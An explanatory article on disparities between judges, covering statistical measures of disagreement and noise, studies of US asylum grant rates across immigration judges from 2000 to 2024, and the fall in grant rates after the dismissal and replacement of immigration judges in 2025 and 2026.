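# Differences between judges and outside influences on legal rulings

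## What a difference between judges can and cannot show

Judges in the same court often decide similar cases differently. Inter-judge disparity is a difference in outcomes that comes from which judge heard the cases and not from the cases themselves. Suppose that two judges in one court are assigned claims at random, and that over a year one grants 60% of them and the other 40%. This example is invented, but the gaps are larger in some United States immigration courts, which decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. Related research studies extraneous factors, which are circumstances that affect a ruling but have no legal bearing on it, such as the time since a judge's last break. Both kinds of study feed an old argument over how far law constrains judges. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Fischman (2014) worked out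 what gaps between judges can and cannot contribute to that argument, and they contribute less than most readers of such studies assume.

### Why the lot matters

A gap of 20 points means little by itself, since the more lenient judge may have had stronger claims. Random assignment, the practice of giving cases to judges by chance, rules out that explanation over enough cases, because each judge in the court receives, on average, the same mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares the arrangement to a drug trial, with judges in place of the drugs. (TRAC, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, is a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains court records through freedom of information requests.) Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag write in *Refugee Roulette* that the most important moment in an asylum case is often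 when a clerk randomly assigns it to a judge.

When cases are not assigned to judges at random, a researcher has to adjust for whatever case details the records contain. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, did this for asylum cases in 2016. As TRAC notes, the agency conceded that it could not rule out differences in the facts and merits of the claims, because it had no measure of them. With random assignment, a researcher can attribute a gap to the judge, or to something that comes with the judge, without such a measure. Random assignment does not explain the gap, however. For asylum, Fischman suggests two possible explanations: judges may read the statutory phrase "well-founded fear of persecution" differently, and some may find applicants' stories more credible than others do.

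Judges' decisions can differ because their cases differ. An immigration court may send all claims by unaccompanied children to one judge, whose grant rate then reflects those claims as well as the judge. The assignment of detained applicants may not be random either. Even random assignment makes caseloads comparable only within one court and one period, because a judge who retired in spring and one who arrived in autumn drew from different pools of cases. When Fischman checked whether applicants of different nationalities were spread evenly over the judges of the New York immigration court in 2003, he found weak evidence that they were not, which he attributed to judges being busy at different times of the year. He therefore limited his analysis to one nationality, one court and one year, and left out the group of claims that included most detained applicants. Yang (2013) points out in *Have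 Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* that random assignment is not universal in the federal criminal courts either, so a careful study tests for it before comparing judges.

Small samples can also make identical judges look different. A judge whose true grant rate is 50% and who decides 100 claims will, by chance, have an observed rate more than 5 points away from 50% a little over a quarter of the time. If a court has thirty such judges, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 20 points on average. TRAC counts only judges with at least 100 asylum decisions, which limits this effect but does not remove it. The gap between the highest and lowest rates in a court is especially affected, because it grows with the number of judges even when the judges are identical.

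The grant rate, the share of claims decided on the merits that a judge grants, can mislead in a subtler way. Fischman found in the New York data that applicants who draw a strict judge are more likely to withdraw or abandon their claims. Many studies leave out those claims, so the remaining caseloads they compare are no longer equivalent, even though the clerk assigned every case by chance.

### Noise and bias

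The usual vocabulary for such differences comes from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). Noise is unwanted variation among judgments that ought to be the same. Bias is an average error in one direction, and it can exist even when all judges agree. Suppose the right sentence for a certain robbery is five years. Four judges who all give seven years have a bias of two years and no noise. If two of them give three years and two give seven, their average is exactly right, and the noise is two years. The average squared error is four squared years in both cases, which is the sense in which Sibony and Sunstein say that bias and noise contribute equally to error. A researcher can see the scatter from the sentences alone, but cannot calculate the bias without knowing that five years was right.

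Noise has three components. Level noise is the difference between judges in average severity. For example, one judge's sentences for the same ten defendants may average longer than a colleague's. Pattern noise is the difference in *which* cases they treat severely. The harsher judge may be lenient on some offences, and the more lenient judge may be harsh with repeat offenders, so the two would rank the ten defendants differently. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge's rulings on like cases from one moment to another, as when a judge sentences more harshly at the end of a tiring day. The old saying that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast is a testable claim about occasion noise.

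The gap between 60% and 40% measures only level noise. Measuring pattern noise requires several judges to decide the same case, which is rare in ordinary court records but possible in experiments. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues interviewed 264 federal judges in autumn 1979 and asked them to sentence sixteen invented offenders, all bank robbers or fraudsters, each described by seven facts. In the 208 interviews analysed, the average prison term was seven years. The features of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the judge's general severity (level noise) for 21%. Slightly more, 22.8%, came from judges giving different weight to particular features (pattern noise), and about half of that came from disagreement over how robbery compares with fraud.

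The judges sentenced offenders described in sketches on cards, and Clancy and colleagues treat the figures as indications rather than measurements of real disparity. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so the design could not measure occasion noise. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect that comparing judges' averages will miss a good part of the disagreement in a court.

### How often two judges would disagree

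Each claim in an ordinary court goes to one judge, and nobody observes what another judge would have done with it. Grant rates alone therefore cannot establish the exact share of claims on which two judges would disagree, but they do limit it to a range. The mathematics for calculating that range goes back to Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding in the mid-twentieth century, and Fischman applied it to courts.

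Suppose one judge would grant a share *p* of a common pool of claims, another would grant a share *q*, and *a* is the share that both would grant. The share that only the first would grant is *p* − *a*, and the share that only the second would grant is *q* − *a*, so they disagree on *p* + *q* − 2*a*. The overlap *a* cannot be determined from the records, but the grant rates limit it. It can be at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, so the judges disagree on at least |*p* − *q*|, the difference between their grant rates. It must be at least zero, or at least *p* + *q* − 1 if the rates add up to more than 100%, so they disagree on at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

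The table shows this calculation per 100 claims for the judges at 60% and 40%, and for a much stricter pair at 10% and 2%.

| Per 100 claims | 60% and 40%, most overlap | 60% and 40%, least overlap | 10% and 2%, most overlap | 10% and 2%, least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the more lenient judge grants | 20 | 60 | 8 | 10 |
| Only the stricter judge grants | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
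| Both deny | 40 | 0 | 90 | 88 |
| **They disagree on** | **20** | **100** | **8** | **12** |

If one judge grants 60% of claims and another grants 40%, they may disagree on anything from a fifth of the claims to all of them. If they ignored the claims and each decided independently at random, at their usual rates, they would disagree on 52%. Two judges who each grant 50% may disagree on anything from none of the claims to all of them, and a study that compares only their averages would find no difference between them.

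Disagreement is at the minimum only if the judges agree completely on which claims are stronger and differ only in where they draw the line. Fischman thinks this is implausible in general, though judges should come closer to it in a narrow field of law than in a mixed caseload. The maximum looks far-fetched, but he gives two reasons why disagreement could be well above the minimum. First, parties tend to settle the clearest disputes, which leaves the courts with cases that could go either way. Second, judges may lean in opposite directions on different types of case. For example, the judges least sympathetic to the ordinary plaintiff in a job discrimination suit may be the most sympathetic to a plaintiff who alleges reverse discrimination.

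On the US Supreme Court, where all the justices vote on the same cases, he could check the range against how often they actually disagreed. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, near the bottom of that range. This comparison covers only one pair of judges, on an unusual court whose members confer.

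Evidence from judges who sit alone comes from Canada. A refused refugee claimant who appeals to the Federal Court must first persuade one judge that the case is arguable and then win a full hearing, usually before another judge. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used the later ruling to check the earlier one. If two first-stage judges let through the same share of claimants but one judge's approved claimants win more often at the hearing, that judge is sorting the claims more consistently. Norris estimates that judges with equal approval rates disagree on about 13% of all claimants. Because judges approve few claimants, this means that an equally severe colleague would have rejected 58% of the average judge's approvals. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than a direct count, and the model assumes that every claim has a single underlying strength that judges perceive with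 error. Even so, judges with identical grant rates clearly disagree about some claimants.

When grant rates are very low, the gap between judges must be small, as with the stricter pair in the table. No gap can exceed the higher of the two grant rates, so a court in which no judge grants more than 10% of claims cannot show a gap above 10 points, however much its judges disagree about individual claims. The small gap does reflect real agreement, since two judges who deny nearly everything agree on most claims. But they agree much less often on claims that have any prospect of success. Of the claims that at least one judge would grant, the pair at 10% and 2% must split on at least 80%, compared with at least 33% for the pair at 60% and 40%. Drawing the more lenient judge multiplies an applicant's chances by five in the stricter pair and by one and a half in the other.

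The same pattern appears in real courts. TRAC found that in 12 of 48 immigration courts, over roughly the six years to 2016, the highest and lowest denial rates among judges were less than 10 percentage points apart. In six of those 12 courts, every judge TRAC counted denied more than 90% of claims, so the gap had to be under 10 points.

With more than two judges, one can average the disagreement over all pairs. The minimum is then the average gap between the two judges' grant rates in each pair. The maximum is lower than the average of the pairwise maxima, because with only two possible outcomes, at least two of any three judges must agree on each case. In a conference draft of his article, Fischman calculated both bounds for Chinese applicants in New York in 2003, where judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. He found that two judges picked at random would have disagreed on between 28.8%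 and 51.7% of the claims.

### The judge's share of the variance

Some studies report a different number, the share of the variance in outcomes that the judge explains. Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. The judge's share is the fraction of that variance that remains after replacing each outcome with the average outcome for the judge who decided it. The share is often tiny, and it is easy to misread.

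The two judges in the earlier example grant 60% and 40% of claims. If their caseloads are equal, the court as a whole grants half. Counting a grant as 1 and a denial as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each judge's average is 0.1 from the court's average, so the variance between judges is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The judge therefore explains only 4% of the variance, even though an applicant's chance of winning differs by 20 percentage points depending on which judge hears the claim.

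A share of variation can mislead because it is based on squared differences, and taking the square root corrects for this. Yang cites an earlier study in which the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in federal sentences in the mid-1980s and 1.24% a decade later. The square root of 0.0232 is about 0.15. If, for illustration, sentences had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 50 months, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average would add between seven and eight months in prison. Yang's own estimates for later years, which she reports directly in months, are 2.6 and then 5.3 for such a judge.

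The judges' share of the variation also depends on what else varies. It will be smaller in a court that hears everything from petty fraud to armed robbery than in one that hears only burglaries, even if the same judges sit in both, because differences between crimes add to the total variation. This is probably one reason why Clancy and colleagues found a share of 21% with sixteen fixed cases, while studies of real sentences find a percent or two. The share in their experiment also varied by outcome, with the judge's general severity explaining 10% of the variation in whether to imprison and 55% of the variation in the length of supervision. A share of variance is of little use for judging what a defendant stands to lose unless the differences are also given in months or percentage points.

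### Consistency and correctness

None of these measures can show whether a ruling was right. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case wrongly and in the same way. When a third judge who decides every case correctly joins them, disagreement rises and the error rate falls. A reformer who looked only at disagreement would conclude that the appointment had made the court worse.

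Disagreement limits how good the rulings can be. If every claim has exactly one legally correct answer, at least 10% of the combined decisions of the judges at 60% and 40% must be wrong. If neither judge ever errs, the law must leave the answer open in at least 20% of the claims. The law may also leave some claims open while the judges err in others, and the minimum error rate falls with each additional claim regarded as open. Fischman puts the minimum for the New York asylum cases at about 20% wrong decisions, assuming every case had one right answer. The data cannot show which combination is the true one, because that depends on what the law requires, and lawyers disagree about that.

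These measures do not detect a bad rule that every judge applies in the same way. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, count as disparity only the variation that comes from the identity of the decision maker. Under their definition, the difference between federal penalties for crack and powder cocaine was not disparity, however unjust one thinks it, because every judge had to apply it. Consistency is valuable even when the rulings are wrong, because it lets people foresee how a court will treat them and spares a defendant a longer sentence than an equally guilty one received in another courtroom.

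Studies of differences between judges are said to test legal realism. The realists, a school of American lawyers most active in the 1920s and 1930s, held that legal rules seldom dictate a result and that judges have wide room to decide on other grounds. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against them that the law is clear and binding in most cases, and Ronald Dworkin argued that it always contains a right answer, even if judges sometimes miss it. A difference between judges refutes only the idea that judging is perfectly objective, which Fischman remarks nobody has seriously held. A follower of Dworkin can attribute the whole difference to error, while a realist can attribute it to law that leaves the result open. Realism also doesn't depend on finding a difference, because many realists thought that rulings followed quite predictable patterns that owed little to the rules. A court whose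 judges all shared the same prejudices would fit their theory even though the judges' grant rates would be identical.

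## Asylum grant rates across immigration judges, 2000 to 2024

People granted asylum in the United States can apply for permanent residence after a year and later for citizenship, while those denied it usually face deportation. For more than two decades, researchers have compared the officials who decide these claims, using government records that identify the judge in each case.

### The route of a claim

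An applicant who comes forward voluntarily files an affirmative claim with the Department of Homeland Security. An applicant whom the department has already caught and wants to deport can make only a defensive claim, which is heard in immigration court. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues described how affirmative claims were handled as of 2007. An asylum officer in one of eight regional offices interviewed the applicant with no government lawyer in the room, and a supervisor checked the decision. Officers granted about 35% of claims and sent nearly all the rest to immigration court, where a judge heard the claim afresh and a government lawyer cross-examined the applicant. About a third of applicants in court had no lawyer, because the government does not provide one.

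Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, not the judicial branch. The Attorney General, who heads the department, appoints them and the members of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews their rulings. The Attorney General can also dismiss Board members or overrule their decisions. An applicant who loses before the Board can go to a federal court of appeals, which is independent but must accept the findings of fact unless any reasonable person would have to reach the opposite conclusion. If the court rules for the applicant, it almost always has to send the case back rather than grant asylum itself.

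In the early 2000s, appeals did little to even out the differences between judges. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft reduced the size of the Board of Immigration Appeals and let single members decide most appeals, often without written reasons. The share of asylum appeals decided in the applicant's favour fell from 37% in the fiscal year ending September 2001 to 13% a year later. The federal courts of appeals also differed from one another. For applicants from the same fifteen countries, the court for part of the Midwest sent back 31% of cases, while three courts in the South sent back fewer than 5%.

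All these officials apply the same legal test, which requires the applicant to have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A fear can be well-founded even if persecution is unlikely, and the Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance might be enough. Persecution has no agreed short definition, so a judge may have to decide whether, say, two beatings by the police amount to it. The judge must also decide whether the applicant is telling the truth, often with little evidence beyond testimony through an interpreter about events in another country. Asylum is also discretionary, so a judge can refuse an applicant who meets the test. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected experienced officials to differ only a little on the law and somewhat more on whom to believe.

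### One court, one nationality

The study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues covers about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004, and 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers from fiscal 1999 to 2005. Haitians and Colombians apply in Miami far more than elsewhere, so a national ranking of judges would partly reflect differences in their caseloads. To avoid this, the researchers first kept only fifteen countries that produced many claims and had a grant rate of at least 30% from either the officers or the judges. They left out judges who sat at the main detention centres. Then they compared each judge only with colleagues in the same court, and finally only on cases from applicants of one nationality. The table gives the results for the four largest courts, counting judges with at least fifty such cases.

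| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Court average | Judges more than 50% above or below the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% | 14% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% | 28% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% | 45% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% | 50% |

Chance does not explain gaps this large. The Los Angeles judge who granted 9% of Chinese claims decided 117 of them, and the one who granted 81% decided 118. With that many claims, the typical sampling error in the difference between their rates is about 4.5 points, and the actual difference is 72. A wide gap also narrows the range of how often two judges could disagree on the same claims. If the Miami judges who granted 5% and 88% of Colombian claims had decided the same claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on between 83% and 93% of them.

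The last column needs more caution. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted a judge as an outlier if the judge's grant rate differed from the court's average by more than 50% of that average. With an average of 30%, outliers are judges below 15% or above 45%. With an average of 67%, only judges below about 33% are outliers, because the upper cutoff is over 100%. The range between the cutoffs narrows as the average falls, as they acknowledge, so part of the rise from 14% in New York to 50% in Miami results from how they defined an outlier.

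Asylum officers differed as much as judges in some offices and hardly at all in others. In an office the government identified only as Region H, one officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none, while a colleague granted 68%. In Region C, the average grant rate for Chinese applicants was 72%, and only three of 42 officers were outliers. Yet officers' grant rates for Indian applicants in the same office ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suspect that the officers disagreed about how much persecution occurred in India, or about how many Indian applicants were lying. This looks like pattern noise. Averaging over all nationalities nearly hides it, since only one in eleven Region C officers was an outlier on the fuller set of countries.

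### Lawyers, gender and earlier careers

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also looked for characteristics associated with a high grant rate. The largest difference they found was between applicants with a lawyer, who won 45.6% of the time, and those without one, who won 16.3% of the time. Lawyers turn down weak cases, so some of this difference would exist even if they had no effect in court. Clients of the asylum clinic at Georgetown University, where two of the researchers chose the cases, won 89% of the time. The two say that they often picked difficult cases because students learn more from them, but the clients are still a small and selected group.

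Gender stood out among the judges' own characteristics, with the 78 women granting 53.8% of claims and the 169 men 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies also had a higher grant rate, 48.2% against 31.3% for those who had spent eleven years or more there. More of the men had worked in enforcement and more of the women in nonprofit organisations, but this did not account for the gender gap. Among judges with no enforcement background, women granted 59.4% and men 39.6%. There was no such gap among asylum officers, where women granted 41% and men 44%.

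These percentages pool judges nationwide, but random assignment makes caseloads comparable only within a court. A female judge in New York and a male judge in Atlanta differ in caseload as well as gender. Women still granted asylum more often in regressions that held the other recorded characteristics constant. This makes caseload a less likely explanation, though the difference may come from something unrecorded that is correlated with gender.

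### The audit with statistical controls

At the request of members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also examined the differences. Its report, *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), analyzed more than 198,000 decisions from October 1994 to April 2007, limited to twenty nationalities and the nineteen courts with the most asylum cases. It used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same.

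Nine factors mattered in GAO's analysis. Seven concerned the claim: the applicant's nationality, the period in which the case was decided, whether the claim was affirmative or defensive, and whether the applicant had a lawyer, had filed within a year of arriving, had included family members, or had ever been detained. The other two were the judge's gender and years on the bench. GAO also tested whether the judge had previously done immigration work for the government or for a nonprofit, but neither was among the nine. The finding about gender therefore held up in a second analysis, which covered some of the same decisions, but the finding about earlier careers is less secure.

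Large gaps between judges remained after these adjustments. In 14 of the 19 courts, affirmative applicants were at least four times as likely to win asylum before the judge most likely to grant it as before the judge least likely to. The same was true of defensive applicants in 13 courts. Because logistic regression compares odds, "four times as likely" probably means four times the odds. If one judge grants 20% of claims, or one for every four denials, a judge with four times those odds grants one for every denial, which is 50% of claims, not 80%.

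GAO also found that affirmative applicants in San Francisco were twelve times as likely to be granted asylum as those in Atlanta. This comparison is weaker than comparisons within a single court because applicants are not randomly assigned to cities and GAO could not measure the merits of their claims, which was also true of its later study.

### The gaps up to fiscal 2024

TRAC has updated its figures regularly since 2006. It found that in the six years to fiscal 2016, half of all applicants were in courts where the highest and lowest judges' grant rates were at least 56 percentage points apart. The next table shows grant rates over time in two of the busiest courts, calculated from the denial rates TRAC publishes. The periods in the table overlap.

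| Fiscal years | New York: judges | New York: grant rates | San Francisco: judges | San Francisco: grant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | 31 | 41.0% to 97.8% | 17 | 2.3% to 84.7% |
| 2012–2017 | 35 | 41.5% to 97.0% | 21 | 2.9% to 90.6% |
| 2016–2021 | 51 | 5% to 95% | 41 | 5% to 92% |
| 2019–2024 | 79 | 7.4% to 96.8% | 50 | 8.4% to 98.7% |

The San Francisco gap in the last row, just over 90 points, is the widest of any court in TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024). New York's gap is 89 points. Growth in the number of judges is one reason for such wide gaps, but it doesn't fully explain New York's, which was already 82 points in 2007, when the court had fewer than half as many judges.

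The gap between a court's strictest and most lenient judges also doesn't show how the rest are spread between them. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) lists results for each judge. In San Francisco, two judges granted 2.9% and 5.3% of claims, and the next strictest granted 47.5%. Without those two, who decided about a tenth of the court's claims, the gap would have been 43 points instead of 88. In Los Angeles, the 34 judges' grant rates ranged from 2.5% to 70.6%, and each was within eight points of the nearest colleague's. Retraining or removing a couple of judges would therefore have narrowed the gap far more in San Francisco than in Los Angeles.

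Some courts have narrow gaps between their judges' grant rates. In fiscal 2019 to 2024, the three judges counted in Omaha granted between 7.7% and 14.2% of claims, a gap of 6.5 points that is small partly because all three rarely granted asylum. The three in Tacoma granted between 34.1% and 42.3%, a gap of 8.2 points. This is a better sign of agreement, because their rates left room for a much larger gap. Tacoma's narrow gap may not last, since the rates of the five judges there with enough cases to count from 2016 to 2021 were 24 points apart.

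TRAC relies on random assignment and does not adjust for any of the factors that GAO controlled for. Its figures can therefore reflect exceptions to random assignment, such as special fast-track dockets, and changes in policy or conditions abroad within a six-year period. For each judge, TRAC publishes the applicants' nationalities and the share who had lawyers so that readers can check for differences.

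A judge's denial rate can vary greatly with the caseload. In TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which covers 2016 to 2021, one judge denied about 14% of claims in San Francisco and nearly 95% after moving to Cleveland. Another denied 27% in New York's main court and 82% in the city's court for detained applicants. These cases are extreme, since the median difference between highest and lowest denial rates was about nine percentage points among the 61 judges who sat in more than one court. They are still a good reason not to compare judges in different cities.

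### Predicting the outcome from the judge's name

If asylum decisions depend so much on the judge, a computer should be able to predict many of them before the first hearing. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tested this on about 600,000 court records in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on four fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. The program received only information available when a case opened, such as the judge, the applicant's nationality and the type of claim, and nothing about what had happened to the applicant.

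Using only the judge's identity, the program predicted outcomes correctly 71% of the time. This is a modest improvement over always predicting denial, which would have been right 65% of the time. Adding nationality raised the accuracy to 76%, and adding everything else raised it to 82%. The paper's abstract gives 80% for judge and nationality alone, which does not match its own results. Some of the accuracy from the judge's identity must also have come from the court, since a judge's name usually reveals the city, and the hearing location alone gave 67%.

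For someone who knows only which judge will decide a case, the best prediction is that judge's more common outcome. If the judge's grant rate is *g*, the prediction is right with probability *g* or 1 − *g*, whichever is larger. For Colombians before the two Miami judges with grant rates of 5% and 88%, it is right 95% and 88% of the time. For judges with grant rates of 60% and 40%, it is right only 60% of the time.

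Predictability therefore depends on how one-sided each judge's rulings are, which is different from how far apart the judges are. If every judge in the country denied 95% of claims, the outcome would be easy to predict whichever judge heard the case. If two judges each granted half their claims, knowing which one had the case would not help predict the outcome, however often they disagreed.

Dunn and colleagues suspect that some judges make up their minds too early. They found that the more predictable judges held fewer hearings before ruling. Predictability varied even among judges with similar grant rates, so it wasn't only due to some judges denying nearly everything. They argue that random assignment rules out the possibility that the predictable judges had simpler cases, but this is true only within a court, not between courts. A court for detained applicants could have quicker proceedings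 and more predictable denials even if its judges were just as open-minded. Nationality can also be a good reason for a predictable ruling, as when a war endangers almost everyone from a country. The results are better evidence that a case's starting conditions matter than that judges ignore what they hear.

### The dispute over remedies

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject the most direct remedy, a quota such as an order that every judge grant between 40% and 45% of claims. Nobody knows the right rate, a court's average may itself be too high or too low, and a fixed range would lag behind events in the countries that people flee. They also do not ask for more detailed legal rules, because they saw no evidence that the gaps came from disagreements about law. The gaps could just as well come from differences in how readily judges believe applicants, which more detailed rules would not change.

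Their own proposals are stricter hiring, regular training, publicly funded lawyers for applicants who cannot pay, and more judges and clerks. In 2006 each immigration judge had to complete about 1,400 cases of all kinds a year to keep up. Asylum appeals would go to at least two members of the Board, who would have to give written reasons. Judges with very high and very low grant rates would discuss their differences and, if that failed, hear some cases together. These joint hearings would also show researchers how two judges viewed the same claim.

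Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also want to move the immigration courts out of the Department of Justice. They worried that judges without secure tenure might rule to please an administration. The dismissals of immigration judges in 2025 and 2026, and the fall in grant rates over the same period, made that worry more pressing.

In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, immigration law scholar Legomsky asks whether the asylum system could become substantially more consistent without unacceptable drawbacks. He argues that consistency depends on factors such as the number of officials who decide, their training and independence, the strength of review, and the complexity and ideological content of the subject. Most of these factors make consistency difficult in asylum cases, because hundreds of judges sit alone, conditions abroad keep changing, and people hold strong opinions about immigration.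 A government could get more uniform rulings by giving judges less independence, but the rulings would then follow the views of whoever was in charge. He concludes, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), that people must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse".

That is a strong argument against quotas and political control, which Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also oppose. It is weaker against training, more staff or lawyers for the poor, which cost money but leave judges free to decide. It also doesn't establish how much inequality to accept. A system could fall short of perfect consistency without having two judges in one building who grant 5% and 88% of Colombian claims.

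Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, agreed that the merits of the cases could not explain the gaps, but she saw them as a repeat of older problems in government agencies, notably in Social Security disability decisions, where officials also decide huge numbers of claims one at a time. A 1972 article by the legal scholar Robert Dixon, which Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite, covered 252 disability hearing examiners. Of these, 153 overturned refusals of benefits in 36% to 55% of their cases, 19 in 66% to 80%, and 26 in 21% to 30%. Dixon found this variation disturbing, though it is smaller than the variation in asylum decisions. The comparison suggests that immigration politics is not the only source of such gaps, although caseloads may account for some of the difference between examiners.

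Attempts to reduce the gaps have had mixed results. In 2006, after TRAC's first report, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered a review, and the Justice Department introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC found somewhat smaller gaps in fiscal 2008 to 2010. Over the next six years, the gaps widened in 12 of the 16 courts it compared. Boston's grew from 11.5 to 37.5 percentage points. TRAC suspects that pressure to clear a growing backlog was partly responsible. Its method may have exaggerated the increase, because most of the earlier figures cover three years and the later ones cover six, and a longer period includes more judges.

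In the late 1990s, Canada's refugee board began checking for large gaps between its regional offices. When two offices' grant rates for applicants from the same country differed by more than thirty percentage points, the board checked whether its information on that country was up to date and had the decision makers discuss their differences. The number of countries with gaps this large fell from more than ten to one or two. These were gaps between regional averages, so individual officials in an office may still have differed widely. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that shared guidance about a country cannot settle whether a particular applicant is telling the truth.

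## Asylum denials after the replacement of immigration judges, 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, immigration judges as a whole have become more likely to deny asylum. The gaps in San Francisco and New York show only how much judges differ from one another, so they would not reveal this shift if all the judges moved together. In the terms used in *Noise*, the shift is a change in the average, which may create a bias or correct one.

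### The fall in the grant rate

Immigration judges granted asylum in 38.2% of their decisions in August 2024 and 19.2% in August 2025, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) puts the rate for June 2026 at 5.5%, or 771 people. Judges denied 94.1% of claims that month and gave the remaining 0.4% some other form of relief.

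The asylum grant rate was lower in February 2026 than in June. The Asylumist, an immigration lawyer's blog, gives 4.9% for February and 5.1% for March, so the rate had levelled off near 5% by early in the year. The TRAC totals in Panthi's *Asylum Grants for Nepalis in U.S. Immigration Courts Fall to Lowest Level* give 6.6% for the fiscal year to September 2026. Its monthly figures for Nepali applicants show no recovery after June, with five grants in July, four in August and three in September.

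The asylum grant rate began falling under President Biden. TRAC measured it at above 50% earlier in his term and 32% at the end, and saw no break in the trend when President Trump took office in January 2025.

Official figures are higher because they use a different denominator. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the Justice Department agency that runs the immigration courts, reported 5,086 grants in the first half of fiscal 2026. Dawn's *US asylum approval rate falls to lowest in a decade* explains that this is 8.8% of grants and denials combined, but 3.4% of all outcomes, which include claims that applicants withdrew or abandoned. Grants made up 45.7% of grants and denials in fiscal 2024 and 24.4% in fiscal 2025.

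The grant rate fell in fiscal 2025 mainly because judges denied many more people. According to EOIR's *Asylum Decisions* (2025), denials more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 38,526 to 82,263, while grants fell by only 18%, from 32,384 to 26,545. In fiscal 2026 grants also fell sharply, to 5,086 in half a year, well under half the previous year's pace.

### Who left and who stayed

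TRAC counts 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal 2025 and 2026, or 38% of the 735 employed at the end of fiscal 2024. Under Biden, about 5% left each year. By February 2026, twelve courts had lost more than half their judges and two had none, according to NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026).

Hiring then picked up. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322, or 43%, had served before Trump returned to office. The other 421 were newcomers, but TRAC reports that only 192 new and 53 temporary judges joined in 2026. It does not explain the difference.

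The administration disproportionately dismissed judges who often granted asylum. The New York judges it fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average, according to TRAC data reported in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (Schuettler, 2025). That was more than 20 percentage points above the city's average before Trump took office. The new appointees had granted asylum about 6% of the time, according to a New York Times analysis cited by the law-firm website MyAttorneyUSA. Many of them had been immigration prosecutors or military lawyers.

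Judges who kept their jobs also denied more claims. TRAC followed the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, and three quarters of them had a higher denial rate in 2026 than in 2021. Among those whose rates rose, the increase averaged 33 percentage points, with a median of 28. The other judges' rates held steady or fell, so the average change across all 130 was at most about 25 points.

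Fiscal 2021 is an awkward starting point because it began in Trump's first term and, by EOIR's count, judges granted only 34% of decided claims that year, compared with 46% in fiscal 2024. A comparison with 2024 might show a larger change. But some of the rise in denials since 2021 probably came before Trump's return, because the national grant rate was already falling.

### Replacement and changed behaviour

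A court's asylum grant rate can fall because stricter judges replace lenient ones or because the judges who remain grant asylum less often. The table shows a hypothetical court where both happen.

| Invented court | Share of decisions | Grant rate before | Grant rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who stay | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Judges who leave, then their replacements | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| **Whole court** | **100%** | **42%** | **8%** |

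The court's asylum grant rate falls by 34 percentage points. Each group of judges contributes its change in grant rate multiplied by its share of decisions. The replacements make 40% of decisions and their grant rate is 55 points lower than that of the judges they succeeded, which accounts for 22 points of the fall. The judges who stayed make the other 60%, and their grant rate falls by 20 points, which accounts for the remaining 12.

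This calculation may overstate the effect of replacement. The judges who stayed cut their grant rate by two thirds. If the departed judges had stayed and done the same, they would have granted asylum in 20% of cases, and the court as a whole in 14%. Replacement would then account for only the last six percentage points of the decline, from 14% to 8%. The correct split depends on whether the departed judges would have kept granting asylum at their earlier rate, which nobody can observe.

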